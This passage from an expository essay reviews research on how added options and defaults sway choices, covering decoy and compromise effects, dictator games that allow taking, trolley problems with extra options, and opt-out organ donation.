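A decoy can also fail because people disagree about which option is worse. Suppose one prisoner robbed a child to help his own sick child, and another robbed a child to help his sick parent. Hao and Lewis assumed the second has the weaker excuse, making him the decoy and the first prisoner the target. For someone who thinks a sick parent is the better excuse, the roles are reversed. Hao and Lewis had asked 57 students to rank features and kept those that more than half ranked in the same order, so a large minority could disagree. In a scenario about which hurricane survivor to rescue, more than 40 percent of choices went to the supposed decoy, and they left that scenario out of their main analysis.

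The researchers then simulated 500 people, each with the rankings of a student chosen at random from the 57. These rankings determined which option, if any, was a decoy for that person. If there was a decoy, the simulated person chose at rates based on Wedell's gambles. If one option was better than both others, the simulated person nearly always picked it. The simulation matched the reversal rates across scenarios fairly well, especially for decoys that were worse on one feature, but it predicted too few consistent answers and too many switches toward the competitor.

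The simulation supports the idea that disagreement about how to rank the options explains part of the variation between scenarios. A decoy should therefore be easier to construct when the options differ in lives saved or money spent than when they differ in people's motives. The simulation is not further evidence for the attraction effect, because it assumes that the effect occurs whenever a person's rankings create a decoy.

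### Policies, candidates and donations

Herne's (1997) *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* extended this research to public policy, and Hao and Lewis cite it as evidence that decoys can change hypothetical policy decisions. In a later experiment with gambles, Herne (1999) found that decoy effects persisted when participants had real incentives, though people might be easier to sway when nothing depends on their answer. Castillo also found an attraction effect with real incentives, but it was smaller than in earlier studies. In policy choices, unlike in these experiments, the person choosing may gain or lose very little personally.

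In a 1995 paper, Pan, O'Curry and Pitts looked for the effect in two elections. According to Hedgcock, Rao and Chen, the paper offered evidence of an attraction effect involving Ross Perot, an independent candidate in the 1992 US presidential election. But Perot is a poor example of a decoy, because he won about 19 percent of the vote. Without him in the race, his supporters' second choices alone could change the ratio between the other two candidates.

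In hiring experiments, researchers can control which candidates participants see. In 1996, Highhouse varied job candidates' interview scores and promotability ratings, and found that including a candidate who was worse than another on both measures could make the other more appealing. Chang and Cikara ran seven experiments with 6,312 participants. In the first, 773 people imagined hiring a consultant. They saw one candidate who was warm but less competent and another who was competent but less warm, and most also saw a third. Hearts and stars showed each candidate's warmth and competence. Participants rated how likely they were to hire each candidate and how much they would pay.

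The third candidate affected how participants rated the other two, but that overall result covers both inferior third candidates and extreme ones who made another candidate the middle option. Across the experiments, inferior candidates "often" helped their targets when the targets went against a gender stereotype, such as a warm but less competent man. The experiments measured ratings rather than a final choice. In the first experiment, participants rated the third candidate before the others so that it would serve as a reference point, so an employer who ignored the weakest applicant might show a smaller effect.

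In the last two experiments, Chang and Cikara removed the decoy and controlled how much participants saw of each candidate's warmth and competence. The gap between the candidates shrank when both features were shown equally. Behavioral Scientist's *Want to Debias Hiring?* says the decoys also worked by drawing attention to either a candidate's attitude or their aptitude. The results are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it, because a decoy could produce a similar change in another way.

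Evidence on donations is thin, and none of these experiments asked people to choose between charities. In the closest study, *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation* (Bateman, Munro and Poe, 2008) found that adding an option worse than just one of the others could significantly affect choices about non-market goods, which are benefits people don't buy in a shop, such as clean air. The laptop and boots scenarios also resemble donations, because people could spend more of their own money for the sake of others, but the results for these scenarios changed most between the two experiments.

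A test with charities would be easy to design. Donors could choose between a programme that restores sight to 10 people and one that treats 300 mild infections for the same gift, and some donors would also see a decoy, a programme that restores sight to only 8. Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, report a consensus that the effect is robust when options are described with numbers, as they would be in this test. But many donors commit to a cause before they see any list, and a decoy would probably have little influence on them.

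## Middle options and wider ranges: compromise effects and giving experiments

A third plan can change people's choices even if it isn't plainly worse than either of the others. Suppose the hurricane list contains plan A (a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people), plan B (a 30 percent chance of saving 33) and a third plan with a 20 percent chance of saving 50. Each plan would save about 10 people on average. But B now lies between the other two in both its chance of success and the number of people it could save, and someone torn between A and B may choose B for that reason.

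Psychologists call this a compromise effect. Option Y is the middle option if it lies between X and Z on every feature. Adding Z to a list of X and Y produces a compromise effect if it raises Y's relative share against X:

$$\frac{p(Y \mid \{X,Y,Z\})}{p(Y \mid \{X,Y,Z\}) + p(X \mid \{X,Y,Z\})} > p(Y \mid \{X,Y\})$$

Unlike the decoy in an attraction effect, the added option may be many people's first choice, so it is harder to tell whether anyone has changed their mind about X and Y.

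### Adding a stricter rule

Suppose a city must choose an air-pollution rule. The light rule would prevent 10 deaths a year and cost each household $20. The medium rule would prevent 20 deaths and cost $40. Residents are evenly split. The council then adds a strict rule that would prevent 30 deaths and cost $60, so the medium rule, previously the strictest, is now in the middle. The table shows invented results for 100 residents.

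| Rules on the list | Light | Medium | Strict | Relative share of medium against light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and medium only | 50 | 50 | – | 50% |
| All three, no compromise effect | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38% |
| All three, weak compromise effect | 35 | 45 | 20 | 56% |
| All three, strong compromise effect | 25 | 55 | 20 | 69% |

If residents had fixed rankings, we would expect something like the second row. People who like the strict rule best would probably have chosen medium over light, so all 20 of the strict rule's supporters would come from the medium rule, and the light rule would still have 50.

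In the third row, 15 residents no longer choose the light rule. Fixed rankings could explain this only if those 15 thought the strict rule was best and the medium rule worst, perhaps because they regard half-measures as a waste of money. The last row violates regularity, so fixed rankings can't explain it.

### Evidence from products

In an experiment in *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras costing about $170 and $240, and half picked each. Another 115 people could also choose a $470 camera. Of these, 22 percent chose the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. The cheapest camera lost more than half its share, even though it was less like the new camera than the middle one was. The same pattern appeared when people looked over five cameras, including these three, before choosing, so the effect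 didn't depend on some people knowing more than others about which cameras were on the market.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had earlier tested the effect on 372 students by moving a set of three options up or down a scale. Among his calculators, those with more functions were also more likely to need repair within two years.

| Calculator | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
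| 8 functions, 1% chance of repair | 5% | – | – |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | – | – | 24% |

People chose the calculator with 16 functions 48 percent of the time when it was in the middle and 26 percent when it was at the end. Part of that difference could come from the change in the other options. But among choices of either this calculator or the one with 24 functions, its share also fell, from 51 percent when it was in the middle to 37 percent when it was at the end. Across five types of product, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 comparisons.

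Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, an option gained both relative share and share of all choices when it became the middle one. Gains in the share of all choices were more likely when researchers shifted a set of three options so that a different one was in the middle, as with the calculators, than when they added a third option to a pair. Results did not differ significantly between undergraduates and other participants.

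The same researchers later analysed 142 observations in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016). People chose middle options significantly more often than other options, but the strength of this effect varied greatly with the experiment's design. The effect was more likely when options differed on more features or on non-numerical ones, and less likely when people traded price against quality. Many ethical choices involve several features and few numbers, so they may be especially prone to compromise effects, though the evidence comes from consumers.

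The researchers also found that three common measures of the effect could lead to contradictory conclusions. In the third row of the pollution table, for example, the medium rule's share of all choices falls by five points, but its relative share rises by six, and it is the most popular of the three rules. Popularity alone is weak evidence of a compromise effect, because many residents may simply want a moderate rule.

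There is much less evidence about public policy. *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* examined middle options as well as clearly inferior ones. Simonson and Tversky expect the effect to be weaker when people have well-established preferences, as many voters do on familiar political questions. If so, adding a stricter pollution rule to the options would mostly affect the choices of residents who had not thought much about pollution before.

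### Why people avoid the ends of a list

Simonson and Tversky think this happens because people give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. For example, a resident might think that preventing ten more deaths is worth exactly $20 more per household, but count a disadvantage twice as heavily as an equal advantage. When only the light and medium rules are available, each has one advantage over the other (+1) and one disadvantage (−2), so both score −1 and the resident is indifferent.

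With all three rules on the list, the medium rule scores −1 against each of the others, for a total of −2. The light rule scores −1 against the medium rule and −2 against the strict rule, because the differences between light and strict are twice as large. The light rule's total is therefore −3, and the strict rule's is the same. The medium rule now wins, even though the resident's view of what a prevented death is worth hasn't changed.

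Sometimes people avoid only one end of the list. When Simonson and Tversky offered a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, people split 51 to 49. When they added a $65 player, only 9 percent chose the cheapest, 48 percent chose the middle one and 43 percent still chose the most expensive. The researchers call this polarization, and they speculate that people see quality as the goal of a purchase and price as a means to it, so the lowest quality on the list puts them off more than the highest price does.

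If residents think of lives and household costs in the same way, adding a medium rule to a light and a strict one would mainly reduce support for the light rule. Simonson and Tversky also found polarization in choices between bets, where adding a middle bet favoured a higher chance of winning over a larger prize. In the hurricane case, a middle plan might therefore draw people away from the long shot more than from the safest plan.

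Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, argues that an option can also seem less extreme because its scores are similar to each other, such as 70 out of 100 on both features. But this balance doesn't always outweigh the option's position. In Simonson's experiment, a mouthwash with those scores got 42 percent of choices when it was in the middle of the list and only 17 percent when at the end.

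In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from longer lists. Longer lists are more likely to contain several extreme options at each end. A council that listed four very strict rules might therefore make each one look less unusual.

### Giving when taking is allowed

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60 percent of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 20 percent of the sum. Economists have often taken this as evidence that people care about fairness or the welfare of others.

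List (2007) tested that interpretation in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* by changing what dictators could do. He recruited students at the University of Maryland and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5 to keep or share. In the standard version, the dictator could give the recipient anything from nothing to $5. In the second version, the dictator could also take up to $1 from the recipient, and in the third, up to $5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but students first earned their money by sorting and handling charity mail for 30 minutes. Each student took part in only one version.

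| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer to the recipient | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

The option of taking a dollar halved the share of students who gave, even though they could still make any gift allowed in the standard version. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect when dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

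The results don't show that people are entirely selfish. In the $5 version, many dictators left the recipient with something. When students had earned their money, 66 percent neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. Treating earned money differently is easy to defend morally, since taking someone's wages is worse than taking a windfall. The options were the same whether or not the money was earned, so they can't explain the difference.

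### Why giving falls

One possible explanation is temptation. Perhaps some students would rather take a dollar than give one, but the standard version didn't let them. Their rankings of the options would then be the same in both versions.

Temptation doesn't fully explain the results. List's averages imply that nine or ten of the 46 students, or about 21 percent, took the dollar. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the options, adding the option to take a dollar would have changed the choices only of those who took it, so giving should have fallen by at most 21 points, but it fell by 36. The share who neither gave nor took should not have risen, but it went from 29 percent to about 43 percent. Because the standard version had only 24 dictators, chance could account for that rise, although the overall fall in giving was statistically significant.

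List suggests that the wider range changes what counts as decent behaviour. In the standard version, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do. Once taking is possible, a dictator can give nothing and still look restrained. This explanation differs from a simple preference for the middle option. In the $5 version, the midpoint was to neither give nor take, but the median dictator took $4.50. Most students who had earned their money chose the midpoint, but that choice also let both people keep their earnings.

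To test whether ideas of decency vary between games, we need to measure them separately from what people do. Krupka and Weber (2013) devised a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Participants rate how socially appropriate each action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This rewards them for reporting what they think others believe, whatever their own opinion.

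Krupka and Weber found that participants gave different ratings in the standard dictator game and in a version where the recipient started with money that the dictator could take. These ratings, combined with people's interest in money, predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the game. People cared about following the norm to a similar degree across experiments. This supports List's explanation, because behaviour can change when the norm changes even if people care about norms as much as before. The evidence is less direct than asking people to rate "give nothing" with and without an added option of taking a dollar, because moving the starting money also changes who seems entitled to it.

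Dictators might also call an action appropriate because it suits them. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) checked for this by collecting ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The ratings didn't depend on the person's role, so self-interest probably doesn't explain them.

It is harder to rule out that participants are guessing what the experimenter wants. If a researcher hands a student $5 and asks whether they want to share it, the student may conclude that sharing is expected. If the student can also take money, they may infer a different purpose. Uninvolved people who read the same instructions could make the same guesses, so their agreement with the dictators doesn't rule out this explanation. List thinks the expectations created by the standard game help explain why students give to strangers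 in laboratories while people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers elsewhere.

Whether it is reasonable to give less when taking is allowed depends on why a person gives. Someone who gives to benefit the recipient has no reason to give less, since a dollar is worth as much to the recipient either way. But someone who gives to avoid looking completely selfish has a reason to give less, because giving nothing no longer looks completely selfish. These two people could give the same amount in the standard game, where taking is not allowed.

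### Suggested donations

Charities also set a range when they print suggested amounts on a donation form. If a form suggests $20 and $50, adding $100 puts $50 in the middle, and a compromise effect would lead more donors to choose $50. But $20 may now look stingy, and some people who would have given $20 may give nothing.

A charity therefore has to track the number of donors as well as the average gift. Suppose the shorter form brings in ten gifts averaging $35, or $350 in total. If the longer form raises the average to $50, it would bring in more than the shorter form with eight donors ($400) but less with six ($300).

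In List's experiment, the range mainly affected how many people gave. In every version, those who gave anything gave 31 to 42 percent of the available sum on average. List extended the range downwards by adding options more selfish than giving nothing, so the nearest equivalent on a donation form would be adding a very small amount, such as $2, which might make a $20 gift look generous. Donors can also usually write in their own amount, and a form that preselects an amount adds the separate influence of a default.

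### Is choosing the middle a mistake?

Choosing the middle option limits how wrong a person can be. Suppose a resident has no idea which of the three pollution rules is right. The medium rule can be at most one step too strict or too lenient, while either of the others could be two steps off. If each rule is equally likely to be right, the medium rule is wrong by two-thirds of a step on average and the others by one step. Simonson makes a similar argument about people who expect others to judge their choice but don't know what those judges prefer.

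This reasoning works only if the strict rule has a real chance of being right. If the council added it just to make the medium rule look moderate, the resident should compare light and medium as before.

Simonson and Tversky make a related distinction between learning about a market and forming a preference. In one experiment, one group first chose between computers whose extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte, while another group chose between computers whose extra memory cost 50 cents per kilobyte. Both groups then made a choice in which extra memory cost $2 per kilobyte. In the group that had seen the higher price, 52 percent chose more memory, compared with 18 percent in the other group. This is reasonable, because people could use the earlier prices to judge whether $2 was a good deal.

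In a similar experiment, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, and each extra coupon meant $10 less in cash. Among people who had first seen gifts in which a coupon cost $5, 73 percent preferred the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent of those who had first seen a price of $15. Simonson and Tversky find this harder to justify, because whether a coupon is worth $10 to someone shouldn't depend on other trades they have seen.

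A resident who doesn't know what it normally costs to prevent a death is like the computer buyer, and can learn something from a longer list of rules. A resident who knows the costs but can't decide how much households should pay is more like the person choosing a gift.

People who choose the middle option don't seem to be avoiding effort. Simonson asked graduate students to think aloud as they chose, and 71 percent of the explanations for middle choices were longer than the median, compared with 32 percent for other choices. Students who picked the middle option were also more likely to say the decision was difficult and to consider both the advantages and disadvantages of their choice. But most of them justified it by saying that it was the middle option or a compromise.

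Being in the middle is a good reason to choose an option only if the options at either end represent something that matters. If low-income households had asked for the light rule and people with asthma for the strict one, the medium rule would give each group part of what it wanted. That would be an argument from fairness, based on the groups' claims rather than on which rules the council happened to print.

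The compromise effect is hardest to defend in Simonson's experiment with calculator batteries. Students could choose a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion, or one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. When only these two were listed, 57 percent chose the 12-hour battery. That share rose to 66 percent when the list included an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40 percent when it included an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6 percent risk. Because students could not choose the extra battery, neither of the other two was a compromise between available options. Students also learned little about the market from the extra battery, because Simonson had already given them the full range of battery lives and corrosion risks.

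## Extra options in trolley problems

Philosophers and psychologists often compare two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, though each act kills one person and saves five. A common defence of this pattern is the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a foreseen side effect of saving others but forbids harming someone as a means of saving others.

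Both cases have only two options. In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) argued that people judge differently once they can see other ways to intervene. In his two-option case, a trolley will kill six people unless the agent uses a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. His four-option case adds two switches. One diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills three people, and the other steers a light trolley into a collision that kills its two passengers. Unger reports that most people think sending the skater is terribly wrong in the two-option case and good in the four-option case. Yet people who see the cases side by side say the act is morally the same in both. If they are right, one of the two verdicts is mistaken, and Unger thinks it is the one against sending the skater.

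In *Off Her Trolley?*, Norcross (2008) describes similar results from several of his philosophy classes. Half the students left the room while the rest judged the four-option case, and 75 to 85 percent of those who stayed said it was at least permissible to send the skater. The other half then judged the two-option case, and in all but one class, 65 to 75 percent of them said that only doing nothing was permissible. All the students said the two switches made no moral difference.

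### Counting who chose what

*When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) reports three online experiments testing Unger's claim. Experiment 1 used his wording and asked which option people should choose. With two options, 83 percent chose to send the skater, which left little room for an increase. With four options, 91 percent of those who chose either to send the skater or to do nothing chose to send the skater, which was not a statistically significant difference. Wiegmann and Meyer suspect that Unger's wording favours intervention, because it spells out the lives saved and taken under each option.

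They then wrote a plainer story in which a train is about to kill nine railway workers. A man called Carl can push a heavy worker off a bridge to stop it, or do nothing. A six-option version adds four other ways to save the nine:

- opening a trap door that drops two workers onto the track
- steering a train with three workers aboard into a collision
- steering an empty train into a collision, which kills four workers on the way
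- diverting the runaway train towards five workers

| Version | Do nothing | Push | Other interventions | Push as a share of all answers | Relative share of push against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 2, two options | 36 | 46 | – | 56% | 56% |
| Exp. 2, six options | 15 | 45 | 26 | 52% | 75% |
| Exp. 3, two options, seen first | 60 | 25 | – | 29% | 29% |
| Exp. 3, six options, seen first | 12 | 60 | 12 | 71% | 83% |
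| Exp. 3, two options, seen second | 22 | 62 | – | 74% | 74% |
| Exp. 3, six options, seen second | 32 | 40 | 13 | 47% | 56% |

In Experiment 2, among people who chose either pushing or doing nothing, the share who chose pushing rose from 56 percent with two options to 75 percent with six. This change is significant and violates Luce's version of IIA. But pushing's share of all answers did not rise. It was 56 percent (46 of 82) with two options and 52 percent (45 of 86) with six, while doing nothing fell from 44 to 17 percent. Neither option gained share when the others were added, so regularity holds.

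These results could have occurred without anyone changing their mind about pushing. Someone who would throw a switch but never push a man has to choose "do nothing" from the short list but can choose a switch from the long one. If all 26 people who chose another intervention would rather have done nothing than push, 41 of the 86 (48 percent) would have done nothing when given only two options, close to the 44 percent who did so in the other group.

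Experiment 3 seems to provide stronger evidence. Counting only the version each person saw first, pushing got 29 percent of all answers with two options and 71 percent with six, which appears to violate regularity. However, the two versions also asked different questions. The six-option version still asked which option Carl should choose, while the two-option version now described pushing as the only way to save the workers and asked, "Should Carl do the proposed action?", with yes or no as the answers.

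That change may have had a large effect by itself. With two options, support for pushing was 56 percent in Experiment 2 and 29 percent in Experiment 3, though the story was otherwise the same. Support also varied between samples given the same question, as 52 percent chose pushing from the six-option list in Experiment 2 and 71 percent did in Experiment 3. Across those two groups, 105 of 170 people (62 percent) chose pushing. When the question had the same form but only two options, 56 percent did, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

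Everyone in Experiment 3 judged both versions, and their first answers strongly influenced their second. Among people who saw the six options first, 74 percent later said yes to pushing in the yes-or-no version, compared with 29 percent of those who saw that version first. The question was worded identically for both groups, so only the earlier list can explain the difference, though people may simply have repeated their first answer. In the group that saw the list first, 60 people chose pushing from it and 62 then said yes to pushing.

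Influence in the other direction was weaker. Among people who answered the yes-or-no question first, the relative share of pushing on the six-option list was 56 percent rather than 83 percent. Still, 25 of them had said yes to pushing and 40 then chose it from the list, so at least 15 changed their answer within minutes.

Norcross's classroom votes are less controlled, but his question lets students say that several acts are permissible, so a student who likes one of the switches can still object to using the skater. If students' opinions were fixed, the vote on the skater would therefore be the same with or without the switches. The large gap between the two halves of his classes is better evidence of a change in moral judgement than Experiment 2 is.

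### When a switch makes pushing look worse

Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, showed 168 students one version each of a trolley problem and asked them to rate every option in it from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve). Five people die if the agent does nothing, and pushing kills one. The switch kills two people in some versions and four in others.

| Options shown | Students | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
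|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | −0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Switch (two die) or do nothing | 42 | – | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch (four die) or do nothing | 19 | – | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch (two die) or do nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch (four die) or do nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

Approval of pushing fell from −0.70 to −1.33 when students could also throw a switch that killed two people. Unger's argument might lead us to expect the opposite. With a switch that killed four, approval of pushing was higher, at −0.24, and students rated doing nothing below pushing.

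The difference between −1.33 and −0.24 is statistically significant, so the number of people the switch would kill affected how students judged pushing. The evidence that adding a switch lowers approval of pushing is weaker, because the fall from −0.70 to −1.33 is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance.

Shallow and colleagues interpret the results as a similarity effect, in which a new option makes people less likely to choose the existing option it most resembles. A switch that kills two people is similar to pushing in the number of deaths, while a switch that kills four is similar to doing nothing.

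The psychologist Amos Tversky explained similarity effects in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects. In this theory, a person picks a feature, or aspect, and discards every option that lacks it, then repeats this with other features until one option is left. The more important a feature is to the person, the more likely they are to pick it first.

The standard example resembles Debreu's two recordings of the same symphony. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's axiom, each of the three would get a third of the trips, so the commuter would drive less often just because the bus came in a second colour. Under elimination by aspects, the commuter first chooses between car and bus, with equal chances, and considers colour only after choosing a bus. The car keeps half the trips and each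 bus gets a quarter.

The same reasoning can be applied to the trolley problem, using invented numbers. Suppose that 40 people in 100 look first for an option that kills few people, and 60 look first for one in which they kill nobody. If the only options are pushing and doing nothing, the 40 push and the 60 do nothing. Adding a switch that kills two people gives the 40 another option that suits them. If half of them choose it, pushing falls to 20 and doing nothing stays at 60.

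But a switch also resembles doing nothing, because neither involves touching anyone. If people begin by ruling out pushing, some who would have done nothing will choose a new switch instead, and the share who push will rise relative to the share who do nothing. This may be what happened in Wiegmann and Meyer's second experiment. Elimination by aspects is therefore consistent with either result, and predicts one only if we know which features people consider first.

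Tversky's theory is also hard to apply here because it is about choices, and these students gave ratings. Taking the blue bus rules out taking the red one, but a student can approve of both pushing and using the switch. Perhaps pushing looked worse because it was no longer the only way to save the five. If so, doing nothing should also have looked worse, since the agent now had a less violent way to help, but the rating for doing nothing barely changed (0.19 and 0.23).

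Shallow and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser that added a second side track, which had one person on it like the first. Fewer people chose to divert the trolley, which suggests that people wanted to avoid deciding which of the two should die. The similarity between the side tracks can explain why each would lose support to the other, but not why more people did nothing.

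### Two emergencies at once

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) combined the switch and footbridge cases. In its first experiment, which had 300 participants, one group could divert a runaway boxcar away from three workers and toward one. A second group could open a trap door and drop a large man in front of a boxcar to save five people. A third group faced both emergencies at the same moment and had time to use only one switch.

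When people saw only one emergency, 75.5 percent diverted the boxcar and 41 percent dropped the man. When they saw both, 18 percent diverted the boxcar, 45 percent dropped the man and 37 percent did nothing. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, whether people were asked what they would do or what they should do. In a third, people rated diverting the boxcar as more moral than dropping the man when they judged the acts separately (6.0 against 5.0 out of 10), but slightly preferred dropping the man when they compared the two directly.

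The researchers think that people who see both cases look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" supports dropping the man, and "never cause harm" supports doing nothing. To justify diverting the boxcar but not dropping the man, people would need something like the doctrine of double effect, which few can put into words. On this view, comparing the cases pushes people towards either dropping the man or doing nothing.

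In the second experiment, people also had to say what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. Many people who refuse to cause harm therefore don't seem to care much whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and if they must cause it, they want to save as many people as possible.

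The fall in support for diverting is not so surprising, since diverting the boxcar in the combined version leaves five people on the other track to die. Six people die if the agent diverts it, four if the agent drops the man, and eight if the agent does nothing. Someone who diverts when only the group of three is in danger, but drops the man when both groups are, may have applied the same standard each time.

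### Why the results differ

Unger had predicted that a single switch would not be enough. When he removed the light trolley from his four-option case, leaving one switch and the skater, people still objected to sending the skater. He also thought it might take three intermediate options before most people accepted pushing a man by hand, because pushing reminds people of bullies and involves more direct contact. Shallow and colleagues added one switch to a case of pushing, so their results don't contradict him. Wiegmann and Meyer added four interventions, but a prediction that allows for more options whenever the first few fail is hard to disprove.

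The results also depend on how people answer. When they must choose one option, the added switches can attract those who refuse to push but don't want to do nothing, which raises the number who push relative to the number who do nothing. This doesn't happen when people rate each option instead.

A longer list may also change how people think. Wiegmann and Meyer suggest that several options with different death tolls make the numbers easier to compare than the ways in which people die. Or people may notice that five of the six options are interventions and assume the right answer is among them, after which it is hard to justify any but the one that kills fewest. An experiment that asked everyone whether pushing is permissible, and added the switches one at a time, could separate these explanations from the effects of the question. (Wiegmann later ran similar tests on professional philosophers.)

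### Which verdict to trust

Unger's argument requires both that people reach a different verdict when they have more options and that there is a reason to trust that verdict. He claims that irrelevant features of the two-option case prevent people from applying their own basic values, and that the extra options free them from this influence.

One of these features is how people group those involved. The skater is on a path beside the track, so he seems uninvolved in the problem facing the six. The added options connect him to it in stages. The three people on the other track are near the same switch as the six, the two passengers in the light trolley are on the same rail network, and the skater, like those passengers, is heavy, on wheels and movable by remote control. Unger also thinks people have a confused moral physics, in which setting a stationary person in motion is worse than redirecting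 something already moving.

Unger supports the point about grouping with two cases in which a man is asleep in his own yard. Most people object to saving six people by causing a trolley collision that sends the wreckage downhill onto the man. Most accept rerouting a small missile from the six to his yard, where it kills him. Unger concludes that the man's right to be left alone on his own property can't explain the objection to the collision. He thinks people accept rerouting the missile because a missile from far away seems to be a problem for everyone on the ground.

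The opposite explanation, which Unger calls the Fanaticism Hypothesis, is that the two-option verdict expresses people's real values and the extra options disorient them. In one form, it holds that a list of death tolls makes people forget everything except the numbers. Unger replies with a version in which every option harms exactly one person. That person dies if the agent does nothing, loses a leg and a foot under one switch or just a leg under the other, and loses a foot if the agent sends the skater. Most people still approve of sending the skater. But this list also runs from the greatest harm to the least, so, like a list of death tolls, it could distract people from how the harm comes about.

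In *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, Kamm (1998) compares Unger's method to the framing effects that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied, in which people respond differently to the same choice depending on how it is presented. Such an effect shows that presentation influences people, but not which presentation leads them to the right answer. Kamm accepts that an extra option can sometimes make a harmful act permissible, as under her principle of secondary permissibility. But that principle doesn't apply here, because the switches don't reduce the harm to the skater.

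Others reject Unger's claim that grouping is irrelevant. According to Kamm, the philosopher David Lewis agreed that grouping and moral physics explain people's reactions but held that they matter morally. If it matters whether a person was already in danger, the added options mislead people by making an uninvolved man look involved. Kamm herself doubts that these features explain the reactions at all.

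Seeing six options first changed later answers more than seeing two first did. Even if this shows that the longer list gives a more stable verdict, stability is weak evidence of truth, because someone who has just said that Carl should push a man may not want to take it back a minute later.

Unger also can't rely on a general rule that more options produce better judgements. Shallow and colleagues gave students three options: pushing one person, throwing a switch that killed two, and doing nothing. 74 percent approved of doing nothing and only 12 percent approved of pushing. Under that rule, these results would count against sacrificing one person to save five. Unger can say that these are the wrong options to free people from distortion, but he then needs a way to identify the right ones that doesn't depend on whether people end up approving of the act that saves the most lives. His theories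 about grouping and moral physics are meant to provide this, so his argument depends on whether the features they describe are irrelevant, which Lewis disputed.

Norcross agrees with Unger that sending the skater is permissible, but he uses the cases to make the more modest point that a firmly held intuition might have been very different if the case had included other options. This is a reason to be less confident in both verdicts. Wiegmann and Meyer likewise say their results don't directly support utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. A utilitarian can say the two-option case is too limited, while an opponent can say the longer list of options corrupts people's judgement.

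## Default options

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Unlike adding a decoy, setting a default doesn't change which options are on the list. In the hurricane case, a relief agency could offer one group of officials plans A and B and say that it will carry out A unless the official asks for B by noon. A second group could see the same plans with B as the default. If A goes ahead more often in the first group, the default must be the cause, because both groups saw the same plans and figures.

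A default effect can't violate property alpha or regularity, because both conditions apply only when options are added to or removed from a list. It does conflict with an assumption behind both, that the list alone determines what a person chooses or how likely each choice is.

### Organ donation

In 2003, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. For one group, the state's residents were organ donors only if they signed up. For a second group, residents were donors unless they opted out. A third group had to choose with no default. Under the opt-in rule, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under the opt-out rule and 79 percent with no default.

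Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. Consent averaged 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries and about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). But the opt-out figure counts everyone who has never objected, whether or not they have thought about it. These consent rates are easy to mistake for donation rates, and Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even eminent researchers misread them. Donation rates differ much less, with Johnson and Goldstein estimating 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, after adjusting for differences between countries.

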